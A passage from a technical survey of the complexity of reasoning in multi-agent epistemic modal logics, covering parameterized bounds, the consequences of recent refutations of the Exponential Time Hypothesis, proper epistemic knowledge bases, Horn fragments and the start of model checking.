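worlds. For m = 100 and d = 2 this is 10,101. If d is fixed, the bound is a polynomial in m, so the whole model can serve as a certificate and satisfiability is in NP. A similar count works for KD45_n. The problem cannot get easier than NP-complete, because propositional formulas have depth zero.

The polynomial's degree is the depth d, so the bound is useful only when d is small. At depth 10, the bound for a formula of length 100 exceeds 10^20 worlds.

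S4 is the exception because of positive introspection. The K_1 translation of a quantified formula needed a copy of its requirements θ for every distance from the root: θ, Kθ, KKθ and so on. In S4_1, Kθ implies all of these, since whatever the agent knows is true and the agent knows that it knows it. The whole translation therefore shrinks to

ℓ₀ ∧ Kθ.

The requirements in θ have depth one, so this formula has depth two regardless of how many variables the quantified formula has. Rybakov and Chagrov give a translation of this form and show that it is satisfiable in S4_1 exactly when the quantified formula is true. Satisfiability in S4 is therefore PSPACE-complete even at depth two.

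The branches can still be long, because in a transitive model every world below the root is only one step from it. In S5_2, K_a θ covers only one of Ann's cells, so the translation has to alternate K_a and K_b, which increases the nesting depth.

### Few facts and shallow nesting

The hardness proof with one fact used deep nesting, and the S4 proof at depth two used many facts. If we fix both the number of facts and the depth of nesting, there are only finitely many kinds of world, where two worlds are of the same kind if they satisfy the same formulas up to that depth.

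At depth zero, only the facts matter, so one fact gives two kinds. At each later depth, a world's kind depends on its facts and, for each agent, on which kinds of world that agent considers possible. If there are N kinds at one depth, each agent has 2^N possible sets of kinds, so with one fact and two agents in K there are 2 · 2^N · 2^N kinds at the next depth. This gives 2 · 4 · 4 = 32 kinds at depth one and 2 · 2^32 · 2^32 = 2^65 at depth two.

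| Depth | K_1, one fact | K_2, one fact | S5_1, one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| 2 | 512 | 2^65 | 4 |
| 3 | 2^513 | 2^(2^66 + 1) | 4 |

For any of the five logics, we could in principle list in advance all the kinds of world that can occur, then have a program evaluate each new formula at every kind on the list. The list does not depend on the formula, so the time is proportional to the formula's length, as in Halpern's result. But with 2^65 kinds (about 3.7 × 10^19), checking one formula of depth two would take more than a thousand years at a billion kinds per second. The tableau procedure is much better for a short formula, even though its worst-case time is exponential.

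### Can the constant be smaller?

In *Parameterized Modal Satisfiability*, Achilleos, Lampis and Mitsou study how the running time for K_1 depends on the numbers we fix. They look for algorithms that take time f(k) times a polynomial in the formula's length, where k is a measure of the formula and f can be any computable function. The list of kinds gives such an algorithm when the measures are the number of facts and the depth, but f is then a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows with the depth.

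They also prove that this tower is unavoidable unless P = NP. The proof encodes a large propositional formula in a very shallow modal one by using worlds to represent numbers. World 0 has access to no worlds. Every other world has access to exactly the worlds numbered by the positions of the 1s in its binary form. World 5, for example, has access to worlds 0 and 2, because 5 = 2⁰ + 2². A formula can identify each of these worlds without using any facts. Depth four is enough for every number up to 15, depth five for every number up to 65,535, and depth six for every number below 2^65536.

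Each numbered world stands for one propositional variable, and a single fact y at that world gives the variable's value. Three more levels represent the literals, the clauses and the whole formula. A propositional formula with 65,535 variables becomes a modal formula with one fact and depth eight. If the running time grew much more slowly than the tower, this translation would give a polynomial-time algorithm for propositional satisfiability.

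Achilleos and colleagues therefore propose two other measures. The first, diamond dimension, estimates how many witnesses a formula can require. After pushing all negations inward until they apply only to facts, we calculate it as follows:

- a fact or its negation counts as 0;
- M φ counts one more than φ, and K φ the same as φ;
- "φ and ψ" counts the sum of the two, and "φ or ψ" the larger of the two.

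A satisfiable formula of dimension k has a model with on the order of 3^(k/3) worlds, a slightly higher order than the 2^(k/2) they state. Requiring two different witnesses at each level uses two units of dimension and doubles the number of worlds, which gives 2^(k/2). Requiring three uses three units and triples the number of worlds, which gives 3^(k/3). The error does not affect their algorithm's running time, which is doubly exponential in k for a fixed number of facts and so allows for far more worlds than this.

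The second measure, modal width, is the largest number of different formulas that directly follow a K or M at any one level of nesting. For v facts, width w and depth d, their algorithm runs in time on the order of 2^(2v + 3w) · d · w times the formula's length. It starts at the deepest level and records which combinations of formulas can be true together, then uses that record to work out the level above.

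The depth d appears here only as a factor, not in an exponent. The formula K M K M K p has width one, as does any longer formula of this shape. Greater depth therefore makes the problem much harder only when each level contains many different subformulas. The method also extends to several agents by checking the record separately for each agent's witnesses.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

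Achilleos and colleagues assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that these two algorithms are close to the best possible. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT (propositional satisfiability with three literals in each clause) takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

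Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to a power on the order of n log log n / √(log n), ignoring polynomial factors. The exponent grows more slowly than n but faster than n^c for every c < 1. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation, and an internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

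A lower bound that assumed the hypothesis may still be true, but it needs another justification. In the table, o(x) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than x.

| What Achilleos and colleagues ruled out | Their assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Depth d: avoiding the tower | P ≠ NP | The bound is unaffected |
| Diamond dimension k: time 2^(2^o(v + k)) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | The bound follows from a weaker assumption |
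| Width w, any number of facts: time 2^(O(v) + o(w)) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | The argument fails |
| Width w, fixed number of facts: time 2^O(w^c) with c < 1 | Exponential Time Hypothesis | The bound follows from a weaker assumption |

For diamond dimension, the proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a modal formula that forces a binary tree with one leaf for each variable. The tree has only log n levels, so v + k is proportional to log n. An algorithm of the kind the proof rules out would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent is smaller than every fixed power of n. The new algorithm is much slower than that, and the bound still holds if we assume that no 3-SAT algorithm is that fast.

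The same modal formulas have width proportional to n, so an algorithm with time 2^(O(v) + o(w)) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(n). The hypothesis ruled this out, but solving 3-SAT that fast is now known to be possible. This removes the reason for thinking that no such modal algorithm exists, but it does not provide such an algorithm.

With a fixed number of facts, Achilleos and colleagues use the numbered worlds instead, and the width w is only slightly larger than n. An algorithm running in time 2^O(w^c) for some c below 1 would again solve 3-SAT much faster. The bound still holds assuming that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n^c) for any c below 1, even when formulas have about as many clauses as variables.

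OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) does not affect PSPACE-completeness, whose proof does not use the hypothesis. It also does not make actual programs faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical propositional solvers.

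### Levels between NP and PSPACE

If we allow quantified Boolean formulas only k blocks of quantifiers, each all ∀ or all ∃, deciding their truth is complete for the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE. The first level consists of NP and co-NP. Limiting modal depth gives no such scale, because satisfiability in K is in NP for every fixed depth.

Das and Marin (2022) look for a measure that does match the number of quantifier blocks in *Modal logic and the polynomial hierarchy*, using validity in K_1. To prove "φ and ψ", we have to prove both parts, which is like a ∀. When all that remains is a series of formulas joined by "or", each beginning with K or M, we have to choose one K-formula and prove that it cannot fail while all the M-formulas are false. This choice is like an ∃. The number of times a proof switches between the two corresponds to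 the number of quantifier blocks.

Finding the proof with the fewest switches could take a very long time. Das and Marin therefore estimate the minimum number of switches from the formula in polynomial time, and they state that the estimate is never too low. They conclude that validity for formulas with an estimate of at most k is complete for the k-th level.

In *QBF Reasoning for Concept Satisfiability via an Optimised Reduction From K*, Hassan and Sattler (2026) object that Das and Marin do not prove that the estimate is never too low. Hassan and Sattler believe that it is too low for some classes of formulas, which would invalidate the classification, but they give no example.

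One is easy to construct. At a conjunction, the estimate follows only the part that has the higher estimate on its own, or the first part if there is a tie. Consider

MMδ ∨ (K(p ∨ ¬p) ∧ KKq),

where δ is any formula that does not contain q. K(p ∨ ¬p) is always true, and the whole formula is valid exactly when δ is. Both parts of the conjunction have an estimate of two, so the calculation follows K(p ∨ ¬p). This leads only one step from the start, while δ is two steps away. At that point only Mδ is left, with no K-formula to choose. Das and Marin's definition does not cover this case, but if we count it as one, the lowest value, the total is two no matter how complex δ is.

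Validity for all of K_1 would then reduce to validity for formulas with an estimate of two, so deciding validity for these formulas would already be PSPACE-hard. The objection therefore seems correct, but it affects only half of the result. Das and Marin's translation of quantified formulas still shows that each of their classes is at least as hard as the corresponding level.

Hassan and Sattler instead translate modal formulas into quantified ones and count the quantifier blocks. In general, each level of nesting needs an ∃-block to choose which K- and M-formulas are true, and a ∀-block to go through the witnesses. A K- or M-formula that is not inside an "or" at its level involves no choice, so its variable can move to the last ∃-block. If this empties an ∃-block, the ∀-blocks on either side merge. If no K or M is inside an "or" after we push negations inward, only one ∀-block and one ∃-block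 remain, whatever the depth. The count is an upper bound on the number of alternations, and Hassan and Sattler note that nobody has shown how to compute the exact number in polynomial time.

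## Which forms of statement can be reasoned about quickly?

Hassan and Sattler's count of quantifier blocks depends on where "or" appears in a formula, so it may help to restrict the shape of formulas instead of their size. Programs could then accept formulas with many agents, many facts and deep nesting, but some statements could no longer be expressed.

### Formulas without "or"

It is not enough to ban the symbol ∨, because ¬(φ ∧ ψ) is an "or" in disguise. We therefore push negations inward until they apply only to facts, and treat M as an operator in its own right. Hemaspaandra, in *The Complexity of Poor Man's Logic*, determined the complexity of satisfiability in K_1 for every selection of operators. These are the main cases, all of which allow facts, negated facts and "and":

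| Also allowed | Satisfiability in K_1 |
|---|---|
| "or", K and M | PSPACE-complete |
| "or" and K | NP-complete |
| "or" and M | NP-complete |
| K and M | co-NP-complete |
| only K, or only M | polynomial time |

A formula without M never requires an accessible world, so we can treat every K-formula in it as true, which leaves only a propositional problem. In a formula without K, the witnesses for different M-formulas share no constraints, so a program can check each one separately.

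Removing M helps less if the axioms themselves require further worlds to exist. *Modal Logics with Hard Diamond-free Fragments* (2014) studies such logics; the diamond in its title is the usual symbol for M. Suppose that Ann and Bob always consider some world possible, and that they both know whatever Carol knows. Then K_a p ∧ K_b ¬p requires two different worlds, and K_c(K_a q ∧ K_b ¬q) makes each of them branch again. If we continue this way, a short formula without M forces a binary tree. Using K_c p ∨ K_c ¬p for the ∃-player's moves, we can again encode quantified Boolean formulas.

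The co-NP-complete case, with K and M but no "or", is what Hemaspaandra calls poor man's logic. Its difficulty comes from agents who may consider no world possible. Take the three formulas

K p,  K ¬p,  M q.

Any two of the formulas K p, K ¬p and M q are satisfiable together in K_1, but all three are not. K p and K ¬p are both true only at a world with no accessible worlds, and M q requires an accessible world. If every world has an accessible world, K p and K ¬p contradict each other.

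Hemaspaandra proves that, in serial models, a conjunction without "or" is satisfiable exactly when every two of its conjuncts are satisfiable together. The proof is by induction on depth. The witness set for a conjunct M ψ contains ψ and every χ for which K χ is in the conjunction. If this set is unsatisfiable, then by induction two of its members conflict. If these are χ and χ′, then K χ and K χ′ conflict, because in a serial model some world is accessible and both χ and χ′ would have to hold there. If they are χ and ψ, then K χ and M ψ conflict. A program can therefore decide satisfiability in polynomial time by testing all pairs of subformulas, starting with the shallowest.

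It can do so even when every model is enormous. For each i from 1 to n, take the two formulas

K^(i−1) M K^(n−i) p_i  and  K^(i−1) M K^(n−i) ¬p_i.

Together these formulas require a separate world at depth n for every combination of values of p₁, …, p_n. With n = 30 there are only 60 formulas, but a model needs more than a billion worlds. No two of the formulas conflict, so they are satisfiable, and the program never has to build the model.

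If the class of models is changed slightly, so that every world has at most two accessible worlds, satisfiability without "or" is PSPACE-complete, as hard as with it. This limit lets formulas express alternatives indirectly. If M p and M ¬p are true at a world, p is true in one of its two accessible worlds and false in the other. If M r is also true, r must be true in at least one of those two. K_1 has no such limit, so r could be true only in a third world.

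### Proper epistemic knowledge bases

In 2012, Lakemeyer and Lespérance, in *Efficient Reasoning in Multiagent Epistemic Logics*, proposed a stricter format for storing what agents believe about one another. A proper epistemic knowledge base, or PEKB, is a set of statements of the form

r ::= p | ¬p | K_i r | M_i r.

Each statement is a chain of operators that ends in one fact or its negation. For example, agent 2 believes that agent 3 considers it possible that agent 4 likes a certain film. The logic is K_n, which allows beliefs to be false or even inconsistent, so K_i means "agent i believes".

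A PEKB cannot contain "Ann believes that p or q", "if p, then Bob believes q" or "Ann knows whether p". It also cannot contain M_a(p ∧ q), which means that Ann considers p and q possible together. The pair M_a p and M_a q is weaker, since p and q may hold in different worlds. K_a(p ∧ q) can be expressed, because it is equivalent to the pair K_a p and K_a q.

For plain facts, a base of this kind is inconsistent only if it contains some fact along with its negation. With operators, contradictions can be harder to spot. Lakemeyer and Lespérance give this example for a single agent:

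K M p,  M K p,  K K ¬p.

M K p implies that K p is true at some accessible world v. K M p implies that M p is also true at v, so p is true at some world u accessible from v. But K K ¬p implies that p is false at u, which is a contradiction. The contradiction depends on all three statements. Without M K p, for instance, the other two are both true at a world from which no world is accessible.

Lakemeyer and Lespérance call the problem of finding such contradictions NP-complete, citing a result by Donini and colleagues on description logic. Strictly speaking, deciding inconsistency is NP-complete and deciding consistency is co-NP-complete, which agrees with Hemaspaandra's table. A certificate of inconsistency lists which M to follow at each step to reach the contradictory world.

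Hemaspaandra's formulas may have "and" inside M, so their hardness does not automatically carry over to PEKBs. But chains alone are enough, as we can show with the exact cover problem. It asks whether, from a given list of sets, one can pick some that together contain every element exactly once, and it is NP-complete. We turn each set into a chain with one operator per element, M if the set contains the element and K if it does not. We then repeat the whole series once and end with p. For the elements 1, 2, 3 and the sets A = {1, 3}, B = {2} and C = {2, 3}, the base is:

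- A: M K M M K M p
- B: K M K K M K p
- C: K M M K M M p
- K K K K K K ¬p

To reach a world six steps away, we must follow some chain's M at every step. Chains with a K at that position also apply in the new world, but we drop any other chain with an M there, because its M may refer to a different world. If we follow the M of A, B, A, A, B and A in turn, both chains still apply in the final world, where p contradicts ¬p.

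In general, no two chains that survive the first half share an element, because only one chain with an M survives each step. In the second half, these chains must supply an M for every element, so they form an exact cover. The series must be repeated because with only one, {1, 2} and {2, 3} would give M M K and K M M. We could then reach the end by switching from the first chain to the second at element 2, even though both sets contain it.

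### Compiling a base

Lakemeyer and Lespérance deal with this difficulty in advance by rewriting the base so that hidden consequences become visible. The target is the prime implicate normal form introduced by Meghyn Bienvenu. A prime implicate of a base is a clause that follows from it and that no strictly stronger clause following from it implies. For a PEKB, the procedure is simple:

1. For each agent i, combine all statements K_i ψ into one statement K_i F, where F is the conjunction of the ψ's.
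2. Replace each M_i ψ by M_i(ψ ∧ F), since whatever i believes also holds in the world that M_i ψ requires.
3. Apply the procedure to the contents of every K_i and M_i.
4. If the result contains both p and ¬p, or contains M_i ⊥, replace all of it by ⊥.

In the three-statement example, this gives K(M p ∧ K ¬p) ∧ M(K p ∧ M p ∧ K ¬p). Inside each outer operator, M p and K ¬p combine to M(p ∧ ¬p), which reduces to M ⊥ and then to ⊥. The formula becomes K ⊥ ∧ M ⊥, so the procedure returns ⊥. It would accept K ⊥ alone, since an agent in K_n may believe a contradiction.

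The work on a base φ takes about |φ|² steps, not counting recursive calls. Each call makes at most |φ| further calls, each on an input no longer than φ and one level shallower. The total time for depth d is therefore on the order of |φ|^(d+2), which is |φ|³ at depth one and |φ|^12 at depth ten.

The growth can be real. Take the statements K K p₀, K M p₁ and M p₂. Their compiled form is

K(K p₀ ∧ M(p₁ ∧ p₀)) ∧ M(p₂ ∧ K p₀ ∧ M(p₁ ∧ p₀)).

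Everything inside the K now also appears inside the M, so p₀ occurs four times. Each further level doubles that number. At depth 20, the base has 21 statements of at most 20 operators each, and its compiled form contains p₀ more than a million times. A program could keep this example small by storing the repeated part only once. But no such technique can compile every base in polynomial time unless P = NP, because we can tell immediately from the compiled form whether the base is consistent.

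For arbitrary formulas, the same normal form can be doubly exponential in length. Much of the saving for PEKBs thus comes from leaving out "or".

### Querying the compiled base

A query can be any formula with negations pushed inward. The answer is "yes" if the procedure finds that the base entails the query, and otherwise "don't know". The rules are these:

- If the base is ⊥, answer yes to everything.
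- Otherwise, answer yes to ⊤ and don't know to ⊥.
- For a fact or a negated fact, answer yes if it is one of the base's conjuncts.
- For φ ∧ ψ, answer yes if the answers to φ and to ψ are both yes.
- For φ ∨ ψ, answer yes if the answer to at least one of them is yes.
- For K_i φ, look for a conjunct K_i Σ and ask whether Σ gives yes to φ.
- For M_i φ, look for a conjunct M_i Σ and ask whether Σ gives yes to φ.

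A simple program needs time quadratic in the size of the compiled base, which may already be exponentially larger than the original.

For a query that succeeds, let p mean that the train is late, q that the meeting is off, and r that it is raining. The base says that Ann believes that Bob believes the train is late (K_a K_b p), that Ann believes that Bob thinks the meeting may be off (K_a M_b q), and that Ann thinks it may be raining (M_a r). Compilation gives

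K_a(K_b p ∧ M_b(q ∧ p)) ∧ M_a(r ∧ K_b p ∧ M_b(q ∧ p)).

Now we ask whether M_a(r ∧ M_b(p ∧ q)) follows, meaning that Ann considers it possible that it is raining and that Bob considers it possible that the train is late and the meeting is off. The procedure goes into the M_a part and finds r. To check M_b(p ∧ q), it goes into M_b(q ∧ p) and finds p and q. The answer is yes, although it depends on all three original statements.

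With an empty base, the procedure misses K_a p → K_a(p ∨ q), which is valid: anyone who believes p believes that p or q. With negations pushed inward, the formula is

M_a ¬p ∨ K_a(p ∨ q).

The procedure answers "yes" to an "or" statement only if it answers "yes" to one side. The empty base entails neither side, so the answer is "don't know". The procedure cannot use proof by cases, so it also misses p ∨ ¬p.

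When the procedure answers "yes", it is always correct. Lakemeyer and Lespérance prove that it also finds every entailed query if we compile the query too, but the query may then grow doubly exponentially. If we don't compile the query, the procedure is complete for queries built from facts with "not", K_i and "and", provided that the parts joined by "and" are logically separable. Roughly, this means that any simple formula that contradicts the parts together already contradicts one of them. For example, K_a p and K_a q are separable, but K_a p and K_a(p → q) are not, because M_a ¬q is consistent with each of them but not with both. Outside this class, the procedure may answer "don't know" even when the base entails the query.

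The method extends to K45_n, which is KD45_n without the consistency axiom. With introspection, two neighbouring operators for the same agent reduce to one if both are K or both are M, and M_i K_i φ is equivalent to K_i φ ∧ M_i φ. But K_i M_i φ is equivalent to M_i φ ∨ K_i ⊥, which reintroduces an "or". Lakemeyer and Lespérance therefore require that stored statements have no neighbouring operators for the same agent. They leave the truth axiom to future work, so PEKBs are more suited to belief than to knowledge.

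### Consistent beliefs make compilation unnecessary

Muise, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Reasoning With Consistent Proper Epistemic Knowledge Bases*, add the consistency axiom and work in KD_n, where every agent considers some world possible. They also assume that the base is consistent, but without the axiom, a consistent base can still entail a statement that none of its members entails alone. In K_n, for example, the base {K M p, M K p} is consistent and entails M M p, though neither statement does so alone. In KD_n, either statement entails M M p on its own.

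More generally, if a consistent base in KD_n entails a chain l, then a single statement in the base entails it. Muise and colleagues derive this from their compilation algorithm, but Hemaspaandra's theorem about pairs gives a shorter proof. The negation of l is also a chain, with K and M swapped and the final fact negated. If the base entails l, adding ¬l to the base makes it inconsistent, so by the theorem two of the statements conflict. Since the base itself is consistent, one of the two is ¬l, and the other entails l.

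Entailment between chains is also easy to check in KD_n. A chain m entails a chain l exactly when both name the same agents in the same order and end in the same fact or negated fact, and m has K wherever l has K. So K_a K_b p entails K_a M_b p, M_a K_b p and M_a M_b p, but M_a K_b p does not entail K_a M_b p. Answering a single-chain query from a base P of depth d takes at most about |P| · d steps, without any preparation. Checking whether P is consistent also takes polynomial time, because any inconsistency comes from a pair of conflicting statements.

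Muise and colleagues also consider storing every chain that the base entails. A statement with k occurrences of K then adds 2^k − 1 others, but a query becomes a lookup that takes constant time on average. They compared the methods on random bases with 3 to 10 agents and a maximum depth of 3 to 10. Lookup was fastest but required the most storage. The direct method was second fastest and required the least storage. Since it beat the compiled normal form in both speed and storage, there is little reason to compile into that form in KD_n.

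Adding introspection removes the troublesome case. In KD45_n, K_i M_i φ is equivalent to M_i φ, and M_i K_i φ to K_i φ, so we can shorten any run of operators for the same agent to its last operator.

To use this method while beliefs change, a program must keep the base consistent. Miller and Muise's *Belief Update for Proper Epistemic Knowledge Bases* gives a polynomial-time procedure that erases whatever contradicts a new belief and then adds the belief. For example, if the base contains K_a p and the new belief is K_a ¬p, the procedure erases K_a p.

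### Adding "knows whether"

The absence of "or" is a nuisance when one agent sees that another has found something out but does not see what. This was Bob's position in the coin example. Miller, Felli and colleagues (2016), in *‘Knowing Whether’ in Proper Epistemic Knowledge Bases*, therefore allow an operator Δ_i in the chains, where

Δ_i φ abbreviates K_i φ ∨ K_i ¬φ.

They report that in the applications they modelled, "knows whether" was the only kind of "or" they had missed.

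Miller and colleagues' motivating example is a search for survivors by two unmanned vehicles. Vehicle 1 has surveyed a point, so it knows whether there is a survivor there. Vehicle 2 sees a survivor at that point and is supposed to infer that vehicle 1 knows of the survivor. If s means "there is a survivor", the inference is from Δ₁ s and K₂ s to K₁ s. This is valid if what the vehicles know is true, but it fails in K_n and KD_n, the logics Miller and colleagues use, because vehicle 1 may wrongly believe ¬s. The base would also have to contain M₁ s, since Δ₁ s and M₁ s together entail K₁ s.

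In K_n, the new operator makes compilation slower. An agent who knows whether φ and knows whether ψ also knows whether φ ∧ ψ, φ ∧ ¬ψ and so on, and the normal form has to list all these combinations. The time bound becomes |P|^(d+2+|P|), with the size of the knowledge base in the exponent. Miller and colleagues point out that a program can restore the |P|^(d+2) bound by splitting up the queries instead, but the result is then no longer in prime implicate normal form.

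For consistent bases in KD_n, they again propose querying without compilation, in about |P| · d steps. But the argument from pairs no longer works. Any two of the statements Δ_a p, M_a p and M_a ¬p are consistent, while all three are not. The query procedure suffers from this as well. Take the base

Δ_a K_b p,  M_a K_b p.

Ann considers it possible that Bob believes p, and she knows whether he does, so she knows that he does. By the consistency axiom, K_b p implies M_b p, so the base entails Δ_a M_b p. The procedure looks for Δ_a M_b p or a suitable statement beginning with K_a. It finds neither and returns "don't know", even though it is complete for queries of this form according to the paper's theorem. Adding K_a K_b p to the base would fix this case. The procedure's "yes" answers are still reliable.

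Miller and colleagues also give a rule for queries with "and" inside M, which replaces M_a(φ ∧ ψ) by

(K_a φ ∧ M_a ψ) ∨ (M_a φ ∧ K_a ψ).

This can double the length of the query at every nested M, and it misses cases in which one statement supports both parts. For example, in KD_n, M_a K_b p entails M_a(K_b p ∧ M_b p), but it entails neither side of the "or".

### Who observes what

Herzig, Lorini and Maffre build their language on who observes which fact, as do Cooper and colleagues in a later logic called EL-O. A basic statement is a fact preceded by a chain of observations, as in "Bob sees whether Ann sees whether p". Formulas can combine these statements with "not", "and" and "or", but an observation operator such as "Bob sees whether" cannot apply to a combination.

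We can study this restriction in ordinary S5_n by reading "sees whether" as Δ. Knowledge of a fact is then definable, because K_a p is equivalent to p ∧ Δ_a p. In the coin example, the information that Bob knows that Ann has looked becomes

Δ_a p ∧ Δ_b Δ_a p.

If Bob also learns that the coin shows heads, we add p ∧ Δ_b p. It follows by propositional logic alone that Ann knows p. The inference about the two search vehicles works the same way.

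Satisfiability for this fragment of S5_n is NP-complete for any number of agents. By introspection, Δ_i Δ_i φ is always true, and so is any chain that contains Δ_i Δ_i. All other chains are independent of one another, so every assignment of truth values to them has a model.

We build the model by starting from a single world and adding other worlds to each agent's cell. If Δ_a c is to be false, we add a world to Ann's cell where c has the opposite value and the other chains keep theirs. If c is a fact, we can change it directly. Otherwise, since c does not begin with Δ_a, it is a chain that begins with another agent, and its value depends on that agent's cell around the new world, which we have not built yet. The chains we need to consider get shorter at each step, so the construction ends. A program can therefore treat every remaining chain as a separate fact and use an ordinary propositional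 solver.

This fragment cannot express partial information. Ann may know that p or q is true without knowing which, but the fragment excludes K_a(p ∨ q) because it applies an operator to a combination. The fragment also cannot express that Bob considers it possible that p and q are both true.

### Compiling arbitrary formulas

*Knowledge Compilation in Multi-Agent Epistemic Logics* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) keeps the whole language of K_n and restricts only the form in which a program stores formulas. A stored formula is an "or" of terms. Each term has a propositional part α and, for every agent i it mentions, one formula K_i β and any number of formulas M_i γ. Each γ must entail β, and β and every γ must also be in this form.

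This condition removes interactions between the parts of a term. For example,

K_a(p ∨ q) ∧ K_a(¬p ∨ q) ∧ M_a ¬q

is unsatisfiable, but only because of all three parts together. In the new form, Ann's two beliefs combine to K_a q, and M_a ¬q becomes M_a(¬q ∧ q), or M_a ⊥. A term is satisfiable exactly when α and every γ are. A program can therefore check the parts separately in polynomial time, as long as the propositional parts are in a form that is itself easy to check.

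Any formula of K_n has an equivalent in this form, so nothing becomes inexpressible. The cost is in the translation, which can make a formula exponentially longer. Fang and colleagues give an example with n pairs of alternatives,

[(K_i p₁ ∧ M_i p₁) ∨ (K_i p₁′ ∧ M_i p₁′)] ∧ … ∧ [(K_i p_n ∧ M_i p_n) ∨ (K_i p_n′ ∧ M_i p_n′)],

for which every equivalent in the new form has at least 2^n terms. This is still much better than the double exponential that prime implicate normal form can require.

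The two forms also make different operations fast. In prime implicate normal form, a program can test satisfiability, validity, equivalence and entailment in polynomial time, but it cannot always conjoin two formulas in polynomial time. With suitable propositional parts, the form of Fang and colleagues allows polynomial-time satisfiability tests, conjunction of two formulas, and "forgetting", which replaces a formula with its strongest consequence that does not mention certain facts. Testing validity, equivalence and entailment in this form is still intractable in general unless P = NP. Entailment takes polynomial time for queries in a matching form, because the program can conjoin the negated query and test satisfiability. The form therefore suits a program that updates a stored description many times and asks about a limited range of goals.

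Fang and colleagues extend their results to K45_n by forbidding neighbouring operators for the same agent. They leave KD45_n and S5_n open.

### Rules without alternatives

Another approach keeps "if … then" but allows only one conclusion. A propositional Horn rule has the form p₁ ∧ … ∧ p_k → q, where q is a single atom or ⊥. Checking whether a set of such rules is satisfiable takes polynomial time, because a program can start from the given facts and keep adding conclusions until nothing changes, without ever having to choose between alternatives.

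In the modal version, a chain of K's and M's may precede each p_j and q, and a series of K's may precede the whole rule. *On Sub-Propositional Fragments of Modal Logic* (Bresolin, Muñoz-Velasco and Sciavicco, 2016) summarises earlier results on these rules by Chen and Lin, later by Nguyen, and by others. Satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete in K_1, T_1 and S4_1. In S5_1, it drops from NP-complete to P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P.

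It may seem surprising that rules without alternatives can still encode the game for quantified Boolean formulas. In the earlier translation, the model chose the ∃-player's moves. Horn rules instead build the tree of all possible moves and work out the winner from the end backwards. We use two facts t_i and f_i for the two values of p_i, and a fact "lost" for positions that the ∃-player cannot win. Let the propositional part be a conjunction of clauses, which does not make the problem easier. In K_1, the rules are:

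- Before move i, require both M t_i and M f_i.
- Carry earlier choices down with t_j → K t_j and f_j → K f_j.
- At the end, write one rule for each clause. The clause p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ p₃, for example, gives f₁ ∧ t₂ ∧ f₃ → lost.
- If the ∀-player makes move i, then M lost → lost, because one bad continuation is enough.
- If the ∃-player makes it, both continuations must be bad. After the move, t_i ∧ lost → a_i and f_i ∧ lost → b_i. Before the move, M a_i ∧ M b_i → lost.
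- At the start, lost → ⊥.

A series of K's in front of each rule makes it apply at the right level. If the ∃-player can win, the full tree satisfies all the rules. If not, the rules make "lost" true at the starting world of any model, which gives a contradiction.

The same construction works for two S5 agents if we replace K by K_a K_b and M by M_a M_b and add the level markers from the earlier proof. For Horn rules, the problem is therefore in P with one S5 agent and PSPACE-complete with two.

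Bresolin and colleagues show that satisfiability becomes P-complete in K, T and S4 if the rules contain no M, and they state that their results extend to several agents. Without M, we can still write p → K_a q, but not p → M_a q, which means "if p, then Ann considers q possible". We can also express some statements about what an agent does not know. For example, p ∧ K_a q → ⊥ means that if p is true, Ann does not know q, and this is equivalent to p → M_a ¬q. But we can no longer write M t_i, so we cannot use the rules to build the game tree.

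Similar restrictions appear in recent work on richer logics. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) looks for polynomial-time fragments of a logic with degrees of truth and probabilities. It builds them from simple clauses that use restricted modal formulas in place of facts, and it sorts these formulas by whether their outer operators resemble K or M.

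| Restriction | Logic | Complexity | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "or" | K_n | Satisfiability is co-NP-complete | Alternatives, conditionals, "knows whether" |
| No "or" | KD_n | Satisfiability is in P | The same, and agents with inconsistent beliefs |
| PEKB | K_n | Consistency is co-NP-complete; compilation takes time \|φ\|^(d+2) | Also "and" inside M |
| PEKB | KD_n | Consistency is in P; a query for one chain takes time \|P\| · d | Also "and" inside M, and agents with inconsistent beliefs |
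| PEKB with "knows whether" | KD_n | Polynomial queries that miss some consequences | Every other kind of "or" |
| Combinations of "sees whether" chains | S5_n | Satisfiability is NP-complete | Knowing that p or q without knowing which |
| Normal form of Fang and colleagues | K_n, K45_n | Satisfiability is in P after exponential compilation | Nothing, but stored formulas can be exponentially longer |
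| Horn rules | K_n, T_n, S4_n; S5_n with n ≥ 2 | Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete | Rules with alternative conclusions |
| Horn rules | S5_1 | Satisfiability is P-complete | The same, and all other agents |
| Horn rules without M | K_n, T_n, S4_n | Satisfiability is P-complete | Also "if p, then Ann considers q possible" |

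## Is it easier when the possible worlds are given?

Each restriction on the form of statements limits what a program can express. We can keep the whole language if we switch from entailment to model checking, which replaces the premises with a single model. But a model leaves nothing open. The premise that Bob knows Ann has looked at the coin doesn't settle whether Bob knows which side is up, while the coin model settles that and every other question about who knows what.

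### The labelling algorithm

To check φ, a program lists its subformulas from the shortest to the longest and marks each of them true or false at every world:

- For a fact, it copies the value from the model.
- For ¬ψ and ψ ∧ χ, it uses the marks that ψ and χ already have at that world.
- For K_i ψ, it writes "true" at w if ψ has the mark "true" at every world accessible to i from w.
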